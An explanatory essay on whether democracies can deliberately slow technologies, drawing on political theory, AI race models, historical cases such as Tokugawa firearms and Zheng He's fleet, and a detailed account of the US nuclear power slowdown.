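# Democratic precedents for slowing or forgoing powerful technologies

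## Why would anyone think democracies cannot slow a technology down?

Technological restraint is the deliberate slowing, limiting or forgoing of a technology that some people want and could pursue. Scientists may agree on a moratorium, a halt they intend to be temporary. A parliament may ban a technique by law. Regulators may cause a regulatory slowdown, adding so much cost and delay that firms stop building even though no statute forbids it. Over the past eighty years, democratic governments and scientists living under them have tried all three in dealing with nuclear power, recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms), human cloning, and heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that the resulting child can pass the change on.

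Political thinkers have argued for half a century over whether a democracy can really do this. Their doubt concerns pluralism more than elections. In a pluralistic system several independent bodies (legislatures, courts, regulators, states, firms, the press, voters) can each act or object. Put as strongly as possible, the case against such systems runs like this:

1. Restraint costs people something now, and most of the benefit goes to others, such as people not yet born or the victims of an accident that never happens.
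2. In a pluralistic system the people who pay can vote, sue, lobby or move their work elsewhere. The beneficiaries mostly cannot.
3. Going ahead takes one willing firm, state or funder. Holding back takes nearly all of them.
4. A single authority without rivals has neither problem. It can order a halt and ignore the complaints.
5. So a free society will sooner or later build whatever is valuable enough to build, and only concentrated power could prevent it.

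In the 1970s, writers on ecology developed the part of the argument about sacrifice. The part about rivals who go ahead regardless is now most familiar from debates about artificial intelligence, where the 2026 calls for a slower pace have made it a practical concern. People who make the argument tend to assume, without examining the idea, that one authority could simply order a halt.

### The argument from sacrifice

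The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave the argument its best-known form. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) wrote that older ethics dealt with effects on people who were alive at the same time and usually close by, and nobody expected the agent to answer for remote consequences. He thought modern technology had made this ethics inadequate, because its effects reach far in space and time, they add up, and many are irreversible, while the knowledge needed to predict them lags behind the knowledge needed to produce them. He argued that this creates a duty of restraint, since being unable to foresee the ultimate results of an action is itself a reason to hold back.

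He then argued that public agencies answer to present interests because only people alive now can make themselves heard. "The non-existent has no lobby," he wrote, and by the time the unborn can complain, the people responsible will be gone. He asked what force could represent the future in the present, and left the question open.

His book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, went further. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, collects its political passages. Jonas assumed that the present course led to universal catastrophe, asked which kind of regime could impose frugality in time, and wondered whether a sobered Marxist state might do better than a liberal capitalist one. He considered a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights", and even leaders who would deceive the public for its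 own good, like the "noble lie" in Plato's *Republic*. According to *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a thesis on Jonas's ethics, autocracy appealed to him mainly because an autocrat can impose unpopular measures without first persuading a majority. The thesis adds a second advantage, which is that a government that does not change every two to six years can hold one course.

Scholars disagree about how seriously Jonas meant his talk of tyranny. *Hans Jonas' Vision of Responsible Politics for the Technological Civilization* treats his ethics as inseparable from paternalism and as leading to a defence of total governmental control. Dinneen thinks Jonas described tyranny as a warning of what necessity might later force on people, hoping to frighten them into moderation while they still had a choice. Jonas's formula, "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", fits both readings. Neither reading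 affects his diagnosis that elected governments give too little weight to people who cannot vote.

The American economist Robert Heilbroner reached a similar conclusion in his essay "The Human Prospect" (The New York Review of Books, January 24, 1974) and in the book *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect*, published the same year. He saw population growth, weapons of mass destruction and environmental limits as converging threats. According to Kirkus Reviews, he argued that civilisation would collapse unless it adopted austerity and the authoritarian government required to enforce it, and that the richest fourth or fifth of American families would have to make sacrifices. According to The Harvard Crimson's review *What Is to Be Done?*, he thought survival over the next fifty years depended on how well capitalism and socialism could adapt, and he expected a new politics of coercion in the longer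 run. The third edition, Heilbroner (1992), still opens with the question of whether there is hope for man.

William Ophuls, an American political scientist, made the most systematic attack on liberal institutions themselves. His *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* (1977) won an award for the best book of its year on American public policy, so his argument was taken seriously. Ophuls thought that individual freedom and limited government had developed during a time of unusual abundance. Once resources ran short, people free to pursue their own interests would ruin the resources they shared. He concluded that protecting those resources would require a more authoritarian form of government.

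Less of this carries over to a particular invention than one might think. Jonas wrote about drugs that control behaviour and about the genetic control of future people, but the political arguments of all three writers are mainly about consumption and growth. They wanted whole populations to live on less. A halt to one line of research requires a sacrifice from a few hundred laboratories or a few dozen firms, and most voters would never notice it. That makes compliance easier to check, but the losers are also few, well organised and aware of exactly what they are losing, which is the kind of group that lobbies best.

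The remedy has problems even on its proponents' own terms. As *On the Outcry of Mute Things* points out, an autocrat also belongs to the present generation and benefits when its interests come first. A successor who does not share the founder's concern inherits the same unchecked power and can reverse the policy overnight. The policy also still depends on public compliance, and people can revolt if they resent austerity enough. Gitlin's review *Coping with the Future* similarly complained that Heilbroner paid too little attention to the limits of human submission to authority. The political theorist Kerry Whiteside, whom Dinneen cites, objected that Jonas compared real democracies with an idealised communist state. Dinneen replies that Jonas did examine actual communist regimes and their difficulties, but then asks whether a well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny has ever existed, and offers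 no example.

Democracies also have tools against short-sightedness. They can write protection of future generations into a constitution, which lets judges who never face re-election strike down laws that violate it. Liberal societies cleaned up much of their air and water after the 1960s, under pressure from voters who had been expected not to care. These examples don't refute Jonas's point about incentives, but they suggest that the incentives make it harder for democracies to protect the future, not impossible.

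### The argument from rivalry

For AI, the worry about sacrifice matters less than the worry about competitors. In *Paths Untaken*, an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, Maas (2022) sets out the sceptics' position before disputing it. Sceptics argue that military and economic competition gives everyone a reason to build powerful systems even at some risk. A developer who holds back alone gives up large advantages and lets others, who may be less scrupulous, build the systems instead. They add that a joint ban would be hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce because the technology develops fast and has both civilian and military uses.

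In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman formally model the competitive part of this argument. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much care to take, knowing that more care will slow it down. In equilibrium, teams skimp on safety in order to win, and adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make disaster more likely. The model doesn't address whether anyone could stop the race, but it includes the mechanism sceptics have in mind, which is that a team that takes more care improves its rivals' chances of winning.

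Defenders are harder to find for the other half of the argument, that one unchallenged authority could simply order AI to a halt. The closest well-known argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom argued that if some future invention put mass destruction within reach of small groups, a world with weak policing and no effective global governance would suffer devastation by default. Only much stronger policing and global governance could prevent it. He presented this as one consideration among others, and acknowledged that such powers could serve a tyranny.

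Bostrom's argument is about governing the whole world. A dictator who rules one country has no rivals at home but still has them abroad, so if foreign competition makes restraint impossible, it does so for autocracies as well as democracies. The claim that autocracies can halt AI where democracies cannot therefore holds only if domestic rivalry is the main obstacle, but people who warn of a race usually mean a race with another country.

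Other commentators make the opposite complaint, that democratic checks make governments too slow to adopt AI. Enow, a master's student in public policy at Oxford, describes this fear in her 2026 post *The 30-Day problem*. She was responding to a Pentagon directive of January 2026 that required new models to be deployed within 30 days of their public release. China's government, she writes, could decide on a Monday and have a system running nationwide by Friday. Enow thinks such haste produces expensive failures. Her example shows that a central command can start things as easily as it can stop them, and pluralism can also do either, depending on who needs whose consent.

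### Many who may block, many who may start

If four independent actors each have a 60% chance of wanting to go ahead with a technology, whether it goes ahead depends almost entirely on the rule that combines their views.

| Rule | Calculation | Chance that the technology goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A single actor decides for everyone | 0.6 | 60% |
| All four must agree | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 13% |
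| Any one of the four may start | 1 − (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) | 97% |

Opinions are the same in every row. Pluralism is by far the most restrained of these arrangements if it means that many bodies can block, and the least restrained if it means that many bodies can start. The single decider falls in between. Because no one can challenge the decision, it depends entirely on how cautious the person in charge is, and at these odds that person goes ahead more often than not.

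In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group of well-meaning agents, any of whom can carry out a project alone. Each agent estimates the project's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The outcome then depends on the most optimistic agent, who is also the most likely to have overestimated the value. Adding agents makes a harmful project more likely to go ahead, even if no agent becomes more reckless. If each agent independently has a 10% chance of proceeding, the chance that at least one does is 34% with four agents and 88% with twenty. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that agents in this position share their evidence, defer to the group's judgement, or require stronger reasons before acting alone. That advice suits agents who want the same thing. It will not restrain a firm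 that expects to keep the profits and pass on the risk, because the firm is not acting on a mistaken estimate that others' disagreement could correct.

*Veto Players* (2002), by the political scientist George Tsebelis, is the standard account of policymaking when many actors can block a change. A veto player is an actor who must agree before policy can change, such as a second chamber or a coalition partner. The step at which that actor can refuse is a veto point. Tsebelis showed that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart. Democracies do not always have more veto players than authoritarian governments. A British cabinet with a secure majority in the Commons is close to a single veto player, while an authoritarian government may contain several.

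The sceptics' strongest argument is that veto players protect the status quo, whatever it is. In most countries, most new technology is allowed unless forbidden, so anyone who wants to stop it must get every veto player to agree. If three bodies must each approve a stop order, and each independently favours it with probability 0.6, the order passes 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The technology therefore continues in nearly four cases out of five, even though each body is more likely than not to favour stopping it.

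If the same three bodies, with the same opinions, operated under a permission rule, the technology could not proceed until all three approved. Each is 40% likely to approve, so it would proceed 6% of the time. The drop from 78% to 6% comes entirely from the starting position, since opinions and the number of veto points have not changed. A democracy with many veto points may therefore be almost unable to stop a technology that is already legal and spreading, and may rarely allow one that needs a licence first.

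All these figures assume that the actors decide independently, but real legislators, judges and executives read the same news and may reach the same judgement. Suppose that the four actors in the table share a single judgement half the time and decide separately the other half. The chance that at least one starts drops from 97% to 79%, and the chance that all four agree rises from 13% to 36%. If they always moved together, every rule would give 60%, regardless of the number of actors. Tsebelis similarly argues that a new veto player whose preferences lie between those of the existing ones adds no obstacle, so one disciplined party in control of both chambers turns two vetoes into roughly one.

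A warning event is an accident or scandal that changes how the public and officials see a technology. It can unite a regulator, a court and an electorate against the technology within months. Competition makes restraint harder, because when one firm starts pursuing a technology, its rivals have more reason to do so too. A restraint that fails in one place is therefore likely to fail in others.

The example also leaves out time. If sessions are independent, a stop order with a 22% chance of passing in one session has about a 70% chance of passing at least once in five. A firm that is refused a licence can likewise reapply with a stronger application. The single decider is also partly unrealistic, because dictatorships have ministries that can disagree. Maas's examples of delay through political or bureaucratic infighting include the Soviet Union's early intercontinental missile force.

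### The Japanese gun and the Chinese fleet

People who want an example of a ruler holding back a technology usually cite one of two cases, the first of which is Japan's restriction of firearms. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted their manufacture and possession, and Japan fought almost no wars with firearms for more than two centuries. Maas lists this as a 250-year firearms ban, among delays caused by top-down government choices. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), plainly written with nuclear disarmament in mind, made the story famous.

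Historians of Japan have been sceptical of the claim that the country gave up guns. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes a countryside with many guns, which villagers kept, often under licence, to drive boar and deer from their crops. The domains also kept guns in their armouries. The shogunate's policy looks more like arms control than abolition, and it was in force during a long peace, when few people had much military use for better weapons. When American warships appeared in the 1850s, Japan rearmed quickly.

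China's example is the fleet of Admiral Zheng He. Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming court sent seven expeditions of very large ships into the Indian Ocean, some as far as East Africa, and then stopped. Jared Diamond contrasted this with Europe in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). One decision at court ended the voyages for all of China, whereas Columbus, after several patrons had turned him down, could keep asking until the Spanish crown said yes. The contrast illustrates the difference between a single decider and a rule under which anyone may start.

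The end of Zheng He's voyages is a poor example of restraint. Edward Dreyer's *Zheng He* (2007) treats the voyages as displays of power meant to bring foreign states into tributary relations with the emperor. They were expensive, officials disliked them, and the court also had to pay for a new capital at Beijing and a Mongol frontier. The court gave up a costly programme, but nobody there thought large ships were too dangerous to exist. Private Chinese merchants kept sailing, often in breach of a ban on overseas trade that the court relaxed in 1567.

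Both rulers could give an order and see much of it carried out. But neither story shows a ruler giving up a useful technology for fear of the harm it would do to others, and neither ruler could control what people abroad did. Europeans kept improving their guns and ships, and eventually arrived with them.

### What counts as restraint

Each of these stories is less impressive once we ask what the ruler actually stopped, and why. The same is true of democratic examples, and four questions can separate most of the strong ones from the weak ones.

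1. Was the technology feasible, and did anyone want it?
2. Did concern about harm cause the restraint, or did cost or technical failure?
3. Did it bind people who wanted to go on?
4. How long did it last, and was there leakage, meaning that the work moved to another country, firm or funding source?

Maas's own list shows why all four are necessary. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it, so the delay involved no restraint. Nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of both risk and expense, and determining how much each contributed takes archival work. In England, inventors and investors who wanted to build mechanised sawmills held back for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them, so they were restrained without any actual law.

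Asking whether a restriction binds also helps separate real restraint from empty promises. A moratorium changes nothing if the only signatories are those with no interest in the technology. Leakage matters for a similar reason, since a national ban that sends every laboratory abroad moves the technology without slowing it. But leakage can be partial, and if the work continues abroad with a tenth of the funding, the ban has still caused a delay. Whether the delay was worthwhile is a separate question.

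Maas's project is the broader of two that have tried to collect such cases systematically. His working list has about 160 candidates, and the published selection includes abandoned radiological weapons, weather control, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. He acknowledges that the causes were mixed, and that only a few cases of restraint appear to have come from genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure.

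The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, uses a narrower test. It looks for cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of downsides that would not fall directly on that actor. This strict definition excludes anyone who stopped for fear of being hurt, though self-preservation is a good reason for restraint and perhaps the most common one.

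By October 2023, AI Impacts' companion list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, included three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Estimates of the forgone benefits are one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century for geoengineering, and between 100,000 and a million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic alone for the vaccine trials. The list also had eleven plausible but unexamined cases, including fracking, genetically modified crops and human genetic engineering. A separate heading covers technologies that people seem to have neglected for other reasons, such as AI during the "AI winters", when funding for the field dried up.

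Both collections are open to bias in two directions. One bias makes restraint look rarer than it was, because a technology that nobody built leaves few traces. Maas points out that new weapons and failed treaties are remembered far better than cancelled projects, and some decisions were never public. When people do remember an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it could never have worked and that its sponsors would have raced ahead if they had thought it could.

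The way the cases were collected creates a bias in the other direction, toward successes. AI Impacts says it searched for possible cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then chose a promising one to study. That is a reasonable way to find out whether restraint is possible, since one sound case would be enough. But it can't show how often restraint works, because nobody looks for the times when scientists, officials or voters tried to hold a technology back and failed. No one has counted those failures, and a list of 160 successes would imply a success rate of 80% if there were 40 failures but only about 4% if there were 4,000.

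## How did the United States slow nuclear power?

Nuclear power is one of the three cases on AI Impacts' list that its researchers had investigated, and the American part is the best documented. Congress never banned reactors, but American utilities went from ordering about forty in 1973 to four in 1975, and they ordered none for about thirty years after 1978. New rules, expensive borrowing and slower growth in electricity demand all affected the industry within about a decade, so analysts still disagree about how much of the collapse regulation caused.

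### An agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. According to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, the government kept ownership of the fissionable material while private firms built and ran the plants. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote the industry and keep it safe. Benson's *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes a triangle of electric utilities, the AEC and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, each of which benefited from supporting the others.

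Most opponents in those years lived near a proposed site, and they sometimes won. Utilities dropped their plans for Bodega Bay, close to the San Andreas fault in northern California, and for Ravenswood, in New York City, after AEC staff indicated that a licence was unlikely. But these fights convinced activists that the AEC was secretive and played down the dangers, and from about 1968 they contested most licences.

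The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from 1970, gave opponents of nuclear power new legal grounds to challenge reactors. It required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their major decisions, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to comply by relying on reports from utilities and other agencies. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to prepare its own environmental impact statement and couldn't limit it to radiation. Reactor licensing then stopped for 18 months while the AEC changed its procedures. The ruling affected 88 reactors in permitting, construction or licensing, according to a count cited in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke 2026).

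Benson found that construction permits the AEC issued before the ruling had taken 14 months on average. Applications already under review at the time of the ruling took 40 months, and later ones took 33. Review times were already rising in the late 1960s, though, so the ruling can't account for the whole increase.

The AEC could have appealed the ruling that local objectors had won, but its new chairman, the economist James Schlesinger, helped decide against it. President Nixon had appointed him to carry out an environmental agenda. That October, Schlesinger told an industry audience not to expect the agency to fight the industry's political and commercial battles.

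A dispute over emergency core cooling, the system that keeps a reactor's fuel from melting if it loses its normal coolant, did further damage. The AEC opened hearings in January 1972, after public criticism from the Union of Concerned Scientists. The hearings lasted about eighteen months and produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony. Critics accused the AEC of suppressing its own engineers' doubts. The agency eventually adopted stricter criteria and, unusually for a major new requirement, applied them to reactors that already had licences.

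Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and the Joint Committee in 1977. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began work in 1975, took over safety, and a separate agency took over research and promotion. Devanney argues in *Conflict of interest yes please* that it was better to have one agency do both jobs, citing the very cheap electricity from plants of the late 1960s. He has a point about incentives, since people will blame a safety regulator for an accident but rarely for a plant that nobody built. But the timing doesn't fit his argument, because most of the increase in construction-permit review times, and the fastest growth in written guidance, came while the AEC still had both jobs.

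### New rules for half-built plants

Regulatory guides are staff documents that describe acceptable ways of designing and building a plant. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) quotes the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, who counted 21 of them in 1971 and 143 in 1978. The real change was somewhat smaller, because the AEC issued its first guides only in November 1970 and, as Benson notes, many of the early ones may have explained existing requirements. The guides were also not binding, although following them was the easiest way to get a licence. Still, staff issued 36 new guides in 1973 alone and revised 30 in 1978, so a builder who planned in 1972 would have seen the guidance change several times before finishing.

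Builders made substantial physical changes to plants, including pipe restraints against earthquakes and barriers to stop one fire or flood from disabling both a system and its backup. The industry's trade association estimated that over the 1970s these changes roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed for each unit of capacity, and tripled the engineering. Some of the changes corrected real oversights. According to IFP, designers had not considered earthquakes before the Bodega Bay proposal.

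A back-fit order applies a new requirement to a plant already built or under construction. Such orders raised costs more than the same requirement would have at the design stage, because crews had to remove finished work, and moving one pipe could mean redesigning the systems around it. Builders who couldn't know the final design wouldn't offer a fixed price. They worked under cost-plus contracts, which cover whatever the contractor spends and add a profit, so contractors had less reason to economise. In a 1980 study, craft workers at nuclear sites reported losing 11 hours a week to waiting for materials and tools, 8 to crowding or coordination with other crews, and nearly 6 to redoing work. Bad site management could have caused most of those lost hours even without NRC orders.

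### Hearings, states and Three Mile Island

A utility needed a construction permit before it could build a nuclear plant and an operating licence before it could switch the plant on. Outsiders known as intervenors could raise objections at a hearing at both stages. The decision on the operating licence came after the utility had spent most of the money.

Intervenors' objections seldom succeeded. Benson reports a 1979 study by the economist Linda Cohen, who found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections in construction-permit cases. Only four of the objections they upheld were major. Yet hearings with objections about accident safety took 11 months longer than others begun in the same year, and objections about environmental review were associated with a delay of about six months. Cohen thought that procedural tricks mostly failed and that the delays reflected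 the regulators' own uncertainty about safety. In Benson's data, the utility withdrew every application that did not end in a licence. The licensing system therefore restrained builders through delay and expense, and hardly ever by refusing a licence.

Federal law gave the federal government sole authority over reactor safety, so states looked for other grounds for restricting nuclear plants. In 1976, California's legislature barred new plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste. That June, voters rejected a stricter ballot measure by about two to one. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, reasoning that a state may decide on economic grounds which power plants it needs. No utility has started building a new nuclear plant in California since.

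On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and partly melted. The NRC moved staff from licensing to the investigation and issued no new licences until February 1980. IFP attributes about 10% of the labour cost and 15% of the material cost of a new plant to the resulting safety changes. According to Pielke, plants that were under construction at the time and completed after the accident had median construction costs 2.8 times higher than earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Costs had already been rising steeply for a decade, so the accident did not cause all of that difference.

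The NRC also began requiring detailed evacuation plans, which needed cooperation from local governments. On Long Island, Suffolk County decided that nobody could evacuate the area around the nearly complete Shoreham plant, and New York State backed the county. When the utility announced Shoreham in the 1960s, it put the cost at roughly $70 million, but it eventually spent nearly $6 billion. The utility won a full-power licence in 1989, but it had already agreed with the state to close the plant in return for rate increases, and Shoreham never ran beyond low-power tests. Seabrook in New Hampshire faced a similar refusal from neighbouring Massachusetts. It opened in 1990, after its main owner went bankrupt.

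### What a delay costs

Overnight cost is what a plant would cost if its builder could finish it in a single night and pay no interest. A real builder borrows for years before selling any electricity. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, use a cost model of a well-run 1,144-megawatt reactor entering service in 1987, with an overnight cost of $1.456 billion and a construction time of 72 months. The median plant of that year took 98 months. Suppose the builder spends the $1.456 billion evenly over the construction period and interest compounds yearly until the plant opens. Rounded to the nearest $10 million, the interest comes to:

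| Interest rate | Built in 72 months | Built in 98 months | Added by 26 months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $190 million | $260 million | $70 million |
| 10% | $510 million | $750 million | $240 million |

The timing of a delay matters as much as its length. If the builder finishes on schedule and then waits 26 months for an operating licence, interest accrues on the entire debt of almost $2 billion. At 10%, that wait costs about $450 million, nearly twice as much as the same delay spread through construction. An objector who can hold up a finished plant therefore has far more power over its owner than one who objects at the start.

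Pielke puts the overnight cost of Vogtle 3 and 4, the two reactors that opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, at about $10,800 per kilowatt. In the second part of *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke puts their total cost at about $15,700 per kilowatt. The difference is roughly $11 billion for the pair, most of it financing.

### How much of it was regulation?

In the mid-1980s, the federal Energy Information Administration studied why nuclear plants had become more expensive to build. Its report, *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, covered reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. In 1982 dollars, the cost including financing rose from about $700 per kilowatt for the earliest reactors to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974 and 1975. Three-quarters of the increase came from using more labour, materials, equipment and land. The rest came from longer schedules, interest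 and rising input prices. Financing would have added more to the increase if inflation hadn't exceeded interest rates in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. After 1981, high real interest rates hurt utilities with half-built plants.

The extra labour and steel could reflect regulators' demands for stronger plants, poor management, or both. Utilities that managed construction themselves built for about 35% less than those that hired an outside manager, and only their costs fell with experience. The Energy Information Administration could not separate the two causes because it had no direct measure of regulation. It used the date construction began as a stand-in, but that date also captured the industry's growing experience. It found that, other things equal, overnight costs rose about 9% for each year later that construction began. Poor management and regulation also compounded each other,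 because badly run projects took longer and so faced more rule changes, each of which delayed them further.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 61 categories of cost for one standard Westinghouse design. It found that 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, meaning engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and similar support. Indirect costs rise when engineers must document compliance, but also when a manager starts building before the drawings are ready, so it is a mistake to quote the 72% as the share due to regulation, as people sometimes do. The compilers of the underlying federal data blamed both compliance work and premature construction, along with the low morale that resulted.

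Estimates of regulation's share of the cost increases differ because they compare different things. According to a 1980 study cited by IFP, tighter regulation between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s raised the cost of a plant by 176%. IFP also interprets data from Eash-Gates and colleagues as showing that regulation caused at least 30% of the later increase. Forsyth and colleagues compare the median 1987 plant with a well-run one, and attribute only 22% of the extra cost and 13% of the extra time to the regulator, and 41% of the extra cost to design and management. Their estimates depend heavily on the levels of competence they assume, and they chose to attribute all rework from incomplete designs to the regulator.

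The 22% also leaves out the large cost of complying with the rules themselves, because both plants that Forsyth and colleagues compare entered service in 1987 under the same rules, and the baseline already includes that cost. The comparison does show how much worse a plant could do under the same rules, since the median plant's overnight cost was 74% higher than the well-run plant's.

None of these studies explains why utilities stopped ordering reactors. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in ten years. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to around 3% or less, at which doubling takes more than twenty years. A utility that had planned for the old trend no longer needed half the plants it had ordered, and many utilities also cancelled coal plants, which required no nuclear licence. The dates support this explanation. When orders collapsed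 in 1974 and 1975, utilities starting construction still expected to pay about $615 per kilowatt before interest and to finish in under six years. They did not yet know that those plants would cost $2,346 per kilowatt and take eleven years.

Falling demand and tight money were probably the main reasons utilities stopped ordering reactors, and regulation did a great deal to keep them from starting again. By the early 1980s, utilities could also see what had happened to others that had ordered reactors. In Washington State, the estimated cost of a group of reactors rose from $4.1 billion to more than $24 billion, and the cancellations ended in a $2 billion bond default.

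### France and South Korea

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. They found that costs rose much less outside the United States, and sometimes fell, and concluded that the technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. This is evidence against the view that safety rules made nuclear power expensive everywhere.

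France took a fairly steady 65 to 90 months to build each reactor in its 900-megawatt series, and costs rose only modestly within the series. In South Korea, according to Pielke, the overnight cost fell from about $3,500 per kilowatt for a reactor begun in 1972 to $1,690 for two begun in 1997, then rose to around $2,000 for some later, larger models.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that overnight costs omit interest, and accused Lovering and her co-authors of selecting data, for instance by ignoring problems with the French figures. The objection about interest is serious for a study of delay, because much of the cost of delay is interest. But interest rates and inflation varied so much between countries and decades that all-in costs partly reflect monetary policy, which is a reason to leave interest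 out. The Korean figures have a separate weakness, because they come from the utility and no independent auditor has checked them. Two of the three researchers behind the dataset worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power.

Bad data probably can't explain all of the difference in construction times. France and South Korea also regulated reactor safety, but each had one dominant state-owned builder repeating a few designs, whereas American utilities bought from four competing vendors and hired many different contractors. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* treats standardisation as a by-product of state ownership and planning. However, repeating a reactor model was not enough by itself to keep costs down. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose for all four of the standard designs that American utilities built most, and that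 the first plant was the cheapest for three of them. Plants with the same reactor model still differed in their other components, their sites and the rules in force when they were built.

Decentralized government may also have slowed nuclear power. Benson found in *Three Essays on the Political Economy of Nuclear Power* that countries with stronger regional governments took longer to build reactors, though the result did not hold in every statistical check.

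### Were the slower plants safer?

Opponents of nuclear power said they wanted safer reactors, and Benson tested whether slower licensing produced them. He used the reports that operators must file with the NRC after events such as unplanned shutdowns, safety equipment failures or releases of radioactivity above the limit. His data covered 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020. Among plants of similar age in the same year, a 1% longer operating licence review was associated with about 0.4% fewer reports. Average reviews had grown from 21 months before the Calvert Cliffs ruling to 82 months for applications filed after it. He estimated that an increase of that size was associated with 42% fewer reports.

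The result held up when he changed the statistical model, but it does not prove that scrutiny caused the improvement. The review ran while the plant was still being built, so a long review could reflect slow construction. He tried to allow for this and for the contractors' experience, but he had no natural experiment to use. Most of the reported events were minor, and nobody knows how many minor events correspond to one avoided meltdown. The length of the construction-permit review had no visible relation to safety. The number of documents a state filed had none either, which counts against the idea that state opposition made plants safer.

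The method may also miss some of the benefit. Benson could measure only differences between plants, and rules that applied to every reactor, such as those on emergency cooling, didn't create any. Most of the improvement since 1984 came later in any case. The typical reactor filed 97% fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984.

### Restraint or a bad investment?

Nuclear power was feasible, and utilities wanted it. New reactor orders stopped in 1978 and did not resume until the contracts for Vogtle thirty years later. Construction continued, however. Dozens of reactors ordered before 1978 opened after it, and nuclear generation more than doubled between the accident at Three Mile Island and 1990. Watts Bar 1 in Tennessee opened in 1996, and Watts Bar 2, begun in the 1970s, opened in 2016. The common claim that the United States built no reactor between 1978 and 2023 is therefore wrong. The slowdown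 stopped the industry's growth, but nuclear power still supplies almost a fifth of the country's electricity.

Concern about harm led to the lawsuits, the safety rules, the California law and the refusal at Shoreham. But slower growth in electricity demand and the high interest rates of the early 1980s would have led utilities to cancel many reactors even without protests. Nuclear power is therefore a weaker example of deliberate restraint than the number of cancelled plants suggests. Most of the people involved were also not trying to stop the technology. The judges in the Calvert Cliffs case, for example, wanted an environmental assessment, and the plant received its licence.

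The restraint stopped some companies that wanted to continue. Shoreham's owner could not run its plant, although it was finished and had a federal licence, and in California no company could start building one. Elsewhere, a determined utility could usually get a licence if it could withstand the delay.

Some of the work continued abroad. South Korea's first commercial reactor was an imported Westinghouse design, and France based its fleet on Westinghouse technology. In the United States, utilities burned coal. *Rethinking U.S. Nuclear Energy Regulation*, published by FREOPP, a think tank that wants looser rules, estimates that the country would have avoided 24 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1979 and 2020 if it had followed the path of France and Ontario. That is an upper estimate of the emissions the restraint caused, because it assumes that without the regulatory slowdown Americans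 would have built as many reactors as the French did, whatever happened to demand. The restraint is now being challenged. *Nuclear power's new rule book* (Joslin, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges, Congress and the president have all moved to change the licensing rules.

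## Do democracies hold back nuclear power more than autocracies do?

The American slowdown can't show whether a less democratic government would have kept building reactors, so researchers have compared countries, often starting with the Chernobyl accident. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and burned. The Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling nearby residents, and Swedish monitors detected the radiation before the government admitted anything. After the accident, the share of people in Finland who viewed nuclear energy positively fell from 35% to 22%. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), public approval has never recovered in many places. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Both accidents were warning events for every country with reactors, whatever its form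 of government.

### Reactor building after Chernobyl

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a draft labeled preliminary, compared 34 countries that have built nuclear plants. It classed 15 as democracies based on their 1985 scores in Polity IV, a dataset that rates political systems. After Chernobyl, the average democracy's yearly net gain in operating reactors fell by about 0.7 to 1.2, depending on what else the paper controlled for. In the other 19 countries, it fell by between zero and 0.3.

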